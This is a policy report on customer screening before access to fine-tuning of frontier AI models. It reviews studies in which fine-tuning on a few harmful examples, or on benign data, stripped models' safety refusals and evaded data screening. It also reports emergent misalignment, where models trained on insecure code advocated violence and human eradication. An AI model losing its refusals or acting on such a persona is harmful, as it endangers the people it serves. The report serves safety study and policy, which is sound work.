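# Customer screening before access to fine-tune frontier AI models

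## Fine-tuning, safety training and what it means to screen a customer

Some AI companies sell fine-tuning, in which a customer brings data or a training goal and the company trains one of its finished models further to suit the customer's work. A hospital might want notes in its own format, and a law firm might want drafts in its house style. Customer screening means checking who the customer is, or what they intend, before granting access to fine-tuning. The idea comes from banking, where anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to identify their customers, watch transactions and report suspicions. People who want something similar for AI usually use the banking term, "know your customer" (KYC).

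The proposal to screen customers matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. The proposal is that companies selling fine-tuning should therefore find out who their customers are, and check more closely where the access is riskier. Whether they should depends partly on how training works and partly on what such checks can find out.

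### How a model learns to refuse

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but has not yet been trained in how to respond to users' requests.

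Post-training comes next, and it needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. It includes safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Anthropic (2026), for example, pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets, then gave it substantial post-training toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

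Safety training works well but not perfectly. Anthropic gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 61 computer-security requests that broke its usage policy, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the time. It helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. The test excluded the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, so it measured the effect of training alone. That effect is stored in the model's weights, which further training can change.

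### Two kinds of fine-tuning

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines fine-tuning as training a model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. Developers use the same techniques in their own post-training, but customer screening concerns outsiders who fine-tune a finished model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts paired with the responses they want. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely.

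Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with scores. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives every answer a number. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, describes the process. The platform samples several answers to a prompt, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with each prompt until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. A grader can be as simple as a test for an exact word, or it can be another AI model with a written marking scheme. OpenAI advises customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

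Reinforcement fine-tuning strengthens what a model can already do some of the time. If the model never succeeds at a task, there is no good answer to reinforce. Fine-tuning on example answers does not have this limit, because the examples can come from any source, including a stronger model.

The two methods also leave different evidence for anyone who inspects a training job. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer's aim usually shows in the example answers, unless the customer has disguised it. In a reinforcement job, the prompts may all be unremarkable and the aim written into the grader, so an inspector who reads only the dataset could miss it.

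### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through the API. The customer uploads data, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving its weights.

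Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning access brings the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. This seems right about what a customer can get the model to do, but less convincing about how the provider can respond, because a provider that hosts the altered model can still read the training data, watch how the customer uses the model and switch it off.

Those options mostly disappear with an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune the weights on rented or private machines, so the developer has no customer to screen. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers can do little monitoring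 after release because they cannot easily trace the versions that spread.

The better the open models are, the more this weakens the case for screening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag in computer security, where the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to a closed model released five months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 evaluations. The institute cautioned that the DeepSeek result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made afterwards.

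### Four activities under one name

A passport can do much to verify a customer's identity, but no document can verify their intent. Writers on AI policy often treat know-your-customer (KYC) screening as a single check that covers both. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to large-scale computing power, describes KYC as a way to verify "the identity and intent of clients".

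Banking rules draw the distinction more clearly. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists four core requirements. Banks must verify who their customers are, verify the beneficial owners of companies (the real people who own or control them), understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) links this monitoring to a further duty to report suspicious transactions. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, has sketched much the same sequence for AI companies. For fine-tuning, it makes sense to combine the two identity requirements and separate reporting from monitoring, which gives four activities: identity verification, due diligence on purpose, continued monitoring and reporting to authorities. Only the first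 two can happen before the customer has access, so only they are screening in the strict sense.

Identity verification confirms that a person or organisation is who it says it is. With a confirmed name, a fine-tuning service can check sanctions lists, recognise a banned customer who returns with a new account, and tell investigators afterwards who ran a training job. The prospect of being identified to investigators may deter some people. But verification doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do. A biology student who wants to make a weapon, and who has a genuine passport and a clean record, looks like any other biology student. People who use stolen papers or a hired stand-in may also pass. Researchers have tested in the field how often banks' own identity checks fail.

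In due diligence, a provider examines the customer's business, purpose and risk. BlueDot Impact contrasts a genuine security firm, which looks for flaws in a bank's systems to fix them, with an unknown entity in North Korea that wants the same help. Those two are easy to tell apart, but a security start-up with three employees and no track record is much harder to judge, since honest start-ups look like that too. A provider can ask what the model is for, check whether the dataset fits that purpose, and find out whether an employer or university will vouch for the applicant. These checks test whether the applicant's account is plausible, and a patient liar can prepare a plausible one. Due diligence also can't identify customers who will weaken a model's refusals by accident, because they have no bad intent to detect.

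Monitoring examines what customers do, as when a bank watches payments. A fine-tuning service can examine the training files, the grader, the finished model's answers to test questions and, while it hosts the model, every later request. OpenAI's guide includes one such check, an automated screening that training and test files must pass before they can be used in a job. Monitoring can catch a customer whose documents and stated purpose were both in order. But it can miss harmful data that looks innocent, it may detect misuse too late, and it ends if the customer can take the weights elsewhere.

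A provider learns nothing new by reporting a suspicion to an authority, but the authority can combine the report with other information, such as a second company's report about the same person or an existing police file. It can do little with a report about an anonymous account, so reporting depends on the identity check. The main drawback of reporting also comes from that check. BlueDot Impact warns that linking verified names to what people do with AI creates privacy harms, and gives the example of people who confide in a chatbot. A fine-tuning customer would more likely worry about patient records or trade secrets in the training data.

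### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

Banks estimate how likely each customer is to be involved in financial crime and check riskier customers more closely, which regulators call the risk-based approach. Standard checks are the default and cover identity, ownership, purpose and routine monitoring. For a low-risk customer, such as the holder of a basic account with small balances, a bank may use simplified checks, which can mean verifying some details later or updating its records less often. For a higher-risk customer, such as a foreign politician, the bank uses enhanced checks. It asks where the money came from, requires a senior manager's approval and monitors the account more closely.

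The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international AML standards, now requires countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower (FATF, 2025). It also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defines as corresponding to the level of risk and effectively mitigating it. On that definition, a bank can err by checking too much as well as too little.

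A fine-tuning service could copy the structure by setting risk tiers, with different checks for each level of access. It might accept a payment card for a small, older model, require identity documents for a frontier model, and review the purpose and ask for a letter from an institution when a job involves virology data. The knowledge behind the tiers would be harder to copy. Banks have decades of cases to help them judge which customers are risky. A fine-tuning provider has far fewer, so it would probably have to base its tiers more on what the model can do than on who the customer is.

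### False alarms and missed cases

Every check makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate customer, transaction or training job that the check wrongly flags or refuses, and a false negative is a malicious one that it lets through. The harm they do can be very unequal. A false positive might delay a start-up's product by a week, while a false negative might do no damage or a great deal.

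Almost all alerts in bank sanctions screening are false positives, according to *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026). The paper describes a bank searching for thousands of listed people among hundreds of thousands of customers. Many of those listed have common given names, transliterated surnames or several aliases.

Loose name-matching is part of the reason. The rest is arithmetic. The base rate is the share of all customers or jobs that are in fact malicious. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact malicious, or in words:

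precision = malicious cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of malicious customers that the check flags, and *f* the share of legitimate customers that it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all customers who are malicious and flagged, and the denominator adds the share who are legitimate and flagged. When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags unless *f* is tiny too. Most flagged customers are malicious only if *s* ÷ *f* is larger than the number of legitimate customers per malicious one. A second review of the flagged cases starts from a higher base rate and can raise precision, though the reviewers will wrongly clear some malicious customers.

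The formula is hard to apply to fine-tuning, partly because providers can only guess at *b*. Their records list anyone who lies successfully as a legitimate customer. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since it doesn't count people who see the identity check and never apply. A check with very low precision could still be worth having if it deterred people who would misuse the model.

### What a case for screening has to show

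An argument for screening fine-tuning customers needs five things to be true.

1. The harm is real. Fine-tuning has to give malicious people dangerous help that they would actually use, which is a stronger claim than that a retrained model answers questions it used to refuse.
2. The checks find or deter the people who would do that harm. Stopping careless people who would have given up anyway adds little.
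3. Those people have no easy substitute. If a refused customer can get much the same result from another provider or an open-weight model, screening causes displacement and not much else.
4. The cost to legitimate customers is tolerable. This includes delay, loss of privacy and wrongful refusal, and also the people who lack the right papers.
5. No cheaper measure does as well. Inspecting the training job, or testing the finished model, might catch the same misuse without anyone asking for a passport.

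How strong the evidence has to be depends on the stakes. A check that stops a small fraction of the people who might cause a pandemic could justify a good deal of inconvenience, but one that stops a small fraction of spammers probably would not. Screening might also be worthwhile only for the few closed models that are well ahead of anything available for download.

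## Experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safety training

Much of the worry about fine-tuning goes back to an October 2023 experiment. OpenAI had recently begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how readily GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small Llama-2-7b-Chat helped with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

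The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

### Removing refusals on purpose

The researchers first imitated a malicious customer by training each model on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They kept those requests out of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and reached 80% with 100.

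Ten examples can't teach a model much about malware or bombs, yet the models answered requests on both after fine-tuning. The same researchers argued in their brief for Stanford HAI that the training had removed the guardrails on what the models could already do, rather than adding new bad behaviour. Qi and colleagues also got harmful fine-tuning jobs past OpenAI's screening of training data.

Both models are now very old. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to break a usage policy, so a vague or wrong answer about a weapon could count as harmful even if it would be useless to anyone who tried to follow it.

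### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on ordinary data from three public collections. Alpaca and Dolly pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs questions about images with helpful answers. The models went through each collection once. The starting rates below differ slightly because the models had different standing instructions for each dataset.

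| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

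Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety every time, though less than harmful data did. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened the most. Llama generally lost more of its safety when the researchers trained it more aggressively than Meta's guidelines recommend, so a customer can make the damage worse just by choosing settings carelessly.

Models newer than those two have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After training on 10,000 additional refusal examples, the Llama model complied with none of the test requests, but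 after fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, it complied with 59.6% of them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports accidental loss of safety in models that take sound as input.

The figures from Guo and colleagues probably overstate what a typical customer would cause. Their training changed every weight in the model and went through the examples five times. It also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%, a drop that a customer building a product might well notice. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, harmful compliance was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, but rose to 44.8% with 5,000 harmless examples.

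### Training on one bad habit

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

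As a control, Betley and colleagues also trained on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code had hardly changed, so the apparent intent behind it must have accounted for most of the difference.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in more settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when graders rewarded it for giving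 bad advice.

They think the model learned many characters from its pre-training text, including some villains, and that narrow training on bad examples makes it act like a villain. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that had become more active after the training. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

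Work on other models has mostly supported this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the relevant internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers would become. Domingues and colleagues still regard the cause as unsettled. Other researchers put more weight on the intent the data implies or on the training process itself, and each group has used different models and data.

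Domingues and colleagues tried to put the measurements on a common footing. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Gemma and Qwen are the newest models in the set, which may be a good sign. But the Qwen result could be an artefact, because the researchers used LoRA, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions most studies use, but it did make the models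 more discriminatory on the broader test.

Emergent misalignment seems to matter more for the reliability of a customer's product than for weapons risk. Of the eight kinds of misbehaviour, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed the least, with no model's average shift above 0.176. It's unclear how often real customers would trigger the effect. Most of the datasets Wang and colleagues used were synthetic. With natural, human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

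### Why refusals are so fragile

Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data might weaken refusals because the model forgets some of its safety training as it learns something else, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Researchers have since studied the models' internals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several findings, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and depends on a sparse set of weights. Fine-tuning can easily disrupt safety training that is this concentrated.

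Guo and colleagues give the most detailed account. They first estimated how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each part of the network. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that sensitivity had risen about elevenfold in one component of the last layer, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions had risen only about 1.2-fold.

They then measured, at each layer, how strongly the model leaned towards refusing or complying with a harmful request. In the damaged model, the leaning towards refusal built up as before, but the leaning towards compliance built up earlier and ended higher.

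In the last step, the researchers copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, prompt by prompt. This restored 97% of the original margin in favour of refusal. So the damaged model still has the information it needs to recognise a harmful request, but fine-tuning disrupts the late stage that turns recognition into a refusal.

If that is right, repair should be easy, and it was in these experiments. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Wang and colleagues found a similar result for emergent misalignment: 200 good examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused.

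Guo and colleagues studied models with seven or eight billion weights, which are small by current standards, so their results don't show whether frontier models break in the same way. But fine-tuning has weakened safety training across enough models and laboratories that a provider would be unwise to assume its own model is exempt. The size of the effect on any particular model is much harder to predict, as the wide spread in Domingues and colleagues' results suggests.

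### Malicious customers and careless ones

These experiments show that a customer who wants to remove a model's refusals and one who only wants a better chatbot can end up with much the same model. Identity verification may deter or expose the first customer, but it does not stop the second from removing the refusals by accident. Stanford HAI gives the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that the process has also removed safety measures.

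Screening the company also doesn't screen the people who use its app. If the fine-tuned model no longer refuses requests that the original would have declined, members of the public could make those requests through the app, even if the provider's identity checks on the company were perfect.

The remedies for accidents are mostly technical and apply to every customer. A provider can warn customers that guardrails may not survive fine-tuning, as Stanford HAI recommends. It can also choose a gentler training method, add safety examples to the customer's data and test the finished model before releasing it. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23%. Safety examples helped in every case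 they tried but never fully restored the model's original safety.

Knowing a customer's identity still has some use after a test shows that a model has been weakened, because the result alone can't show whether the customer intended this. A provider that knows who the customer is and what they said the model was for can better decide whether to offer help or close the account.

The case for screening customers therefore depends on the risk from malicious ones. Accidental damage to safety training is probably far more common, since most customers presumably have ordinary aims, but it is a reason to test models rather than to check customers' identities.

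### How much danger a model without refusals adds

The danger that fine-tuning adds is how much more someone could do with the altered model than without it. Researchers call this kind of gain uplift.

Refusals do prevent models from giving some help. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reported in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) on a test of 27 models with terrorism-related requests. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals. Two publicly available versions with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

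But models with intact safety training can also help with harmful requests. About a third of all the responses in Hadley's test gave assistance beyond an ordinary web search, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. A person willing to lie about their reasons may not need to fine-tune a model. Hadley also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but he doesn't connect any of them to a model stripped of its safety training.

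How much safety protection fine-tuning can remove depends on the model. In *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals on dangerous biology, no open-weight model came close to the best closed models, so removing refusals from a closed frontier model would make a bigger difference. Some of a closed model's protection comes from separate filters that the provider runs on requests and answers. Fine-tuning doesn't alter those filters, so a provider that hosts the fine-tuned model can keep them in place.

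The best evidence on whether AI help gives people dangerous skills comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was a standard laboratory tool. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so they can't explain the result.

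Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at cell culture, 68.8% against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

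So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't prove that the models were no help. It does make a very large effect unlikely for novices with those models. One place they got stuck was the cloning task, for which the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

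Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, in some cases with up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices with mid-2025 models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Safeguards hardly hindered them, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Fine-tuning away the refusals would have added little for questions like these, which mostly look like ordinary science.

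How much of this still holds in late 2026 depends on what held the novices back. Some obstacles were physical, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and a better model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill. Others were errors by the models, which have probably become rarer. People have also had another year to learn how to get good answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. It's most useful now as a baseline and as a reminder that high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. Because the participants were novices, the study is also weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model that never refuses.

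Repeating the trial with current models would be very useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Two developers measured more directly what fine-tuning adds before releasing the weights of their own models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the fine-tuned model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better in biology than existing open-weight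 models.

In 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines did a similar exercise with its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions tuned to comply with harmful requests provided no new uplift on weapons or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Both companies were deciding whether to publish their own models, and both compared them with models that were already available. That is a sensible test for a release, but it shows only that the altered models were little or no worse than others in circulation, not that they were harmless. A closed frontier model that is months ahead of anything downloadable could fail it. Both companies also tested models, not people.

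## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: identity checks and closure

OpenAI ran the best-known service for fine-tuning closed models. It launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by the following April thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). That is several hundred models a day or more, a lot to review by hand. OpenAI screened training data automatically. In 2025 it required an identity check for one kind of fine-tuning, and a year later it began closing the service.

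### Which customers had to verify

In 2025 OpenAI released two new fine-tuning options. According to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, only verified organisations could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Every customer on a paid tier could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest and fastest model at the time.

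The split partly followed the models' capability. OpenAI had never before let customers in general train one of its reasoning models. GPT-4.1 nano was much weaker, scoring 50.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Even if training had removed all its refusals, it would probably have been of limited help to someone with dangerous plans.

The split makes less sense if it is based on the risk of each training method. Both methods can make a model misbehave, but Qi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cheaply. A provider that ranked the two methods by how easily a malicious customer could use them would have at least as much reason to check customers who use supervised fine-tuning.

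OpenAI may have meant the identity check to be temporary. It first offered reinforcement fine-tuning to invited partners, then to verified organisations, and McKay reports that it planned to extend access further. This looks more like the staged release of a new product than a settled judgement about risk.

### How verification works

OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, updated in August 2026, covers verification for the company's products in general. A product may require a business check, an identity check or both.

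For the business check, the applicant gives the organisation's address, contact details and legal name exactly as it appears in official records. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for the organisation. The applicant must accurately describe what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may then compare the answers with business or tax registers and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". It can approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

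For the identity check, the applicant photographs an original, physical identity document issued by the government of a supported country, and takes a selfie if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify several.

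Nobody can manually override a failed identity check, and OpenAI gives no further details about the decision. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, depending on the product. Rejected applicants keep the access they already had.

In banking terms, this is mostly identity verification, though the question about intended use adds a little due diligence. The listed requirements don't include identifying a company's beneficial owners, so a properly registered company with a presentable employee might pass regardless of who controls it.

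The limit of one organisation per person is probably the most useful part of the identity check against a determined abuser. A banned customer can open a new email account in minutes, but to verify again they would need another person's identity document and perhaps that person's face. The limit could also inconvenience an honest consultant who sets up accounts for several clients.

### Checks on the data and the finished model

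OpenAI added identity verification to the automated checks it ran on training jobs. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI screens a training file when the customer first starts a job with it. Files can contain up to 50,000 examples, and larger ones take longer to screen. Once a file passes, the customer can use it again without waiting.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed tests, and OpenAI blocks deployment if the model exceeds any of them. If a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model also goes through safety screening before the customer can use it.

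The test of the finished model can catch accidental damage and harmful graders, which a scan of the files could miss. Its categories mostly cover offensive or plainly illegal content, though, and none specifically covers biological weapons or malware. The category for illegal acts should catch a model that explains how to build a bomb, but a model that gives expert help with virology might pass because its answers could look like ordinary science.

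OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed, so they can correct the data and try again. A malicious customer can use the same information to adjust a dataset until the model passes. Identity verification could help a provider notice when the same person keeps failing the same test.

### Who the identity check keeps out

Some legitimate customers can't pass these checks. OpenAI doesn't accept documents from unsupported countries, expired documents, student cards, scans or digital driving licences. A person whose only current identification is on their phone would fail. Someone whose selfie doesn't match an old passport photograph might also fail.

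Independent safety researchers can complete the identity check with a passport. If a product also requires the business check, those who work alone may have no registration documents to show.

At least one safety researcher found verification easy when trying reinforcement fine-tuning about a month after its general release. The researcher had to upload pictures of an identity document and their face, and OpenAI approved the application immediately. But a job with only 14 training examples then took two hours. The researcher thought it would have taken about 20 minutes without the start-up time, data validation and final policy tests. One person's experience is little evidence of how often OpenAI wrongly rejected people, but it shows that an identity check need not add much delay.

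The same researcher warned that OpenAI's moderation of training jobs might obstruct some safety research, though the company might agree to lift it. This could be a bigger problem for researchers than showing a passport. Someone who studies emergent misalignment has to train a model on insecure code or bad advice, and a data filter may well block that data. Customer screening can therefore also widen access for some people, because a provider that knows who the researcher is and what the experiment is for has better grounds to make an exception.

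Failing the identity check had modest consequences in 2025. A rejected customer could not fine-tune o4-mini but could still fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano.

### The closure

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base models.

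OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, including their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, so the option with the identity check has ended before the service as a whole. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of them just before the January training deadline will have little more than a week to use the result.

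OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster. As a result, it said, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety.

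People outside OpenAI have suggested other motives for the closure. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one customer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and time-consuming for both sellers and users.

The timetable doesn't suggest an urgent safety problem either, since active customers kept their access for eight months after the announcement. OpenAI's decision to shut out new customers first is only weak evidence of a safety motive. A risk-based system would be most cautious about customers with no track record, but companies also often retire products this way. On the public evidence, the closure was a commercial decision, although safety may have played a part because screening every dataset and testing every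 model costs money.

### Closed models that customers can still fine-tune

Several companies still sell fine-tuning of closed models. The table shows the latest information on each, though Microsoft, Google and Amazon may have changed their offers since the dates shown.

| Seller | Closed models | Who can start a job | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | November 2026 |
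| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Invited customers | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | June 2026 |
| Google | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers | July 2026 |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock customers | November 2025 |

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, and has offered fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) said that Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models from April, and encouraged people who weren't yet customers to bring their training data over by the end of March. As of June, Microsoft planned to let existing customers fine-tune its older OpenAI models until at least April 2027, and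 new customers until the base models retired in October 2026.

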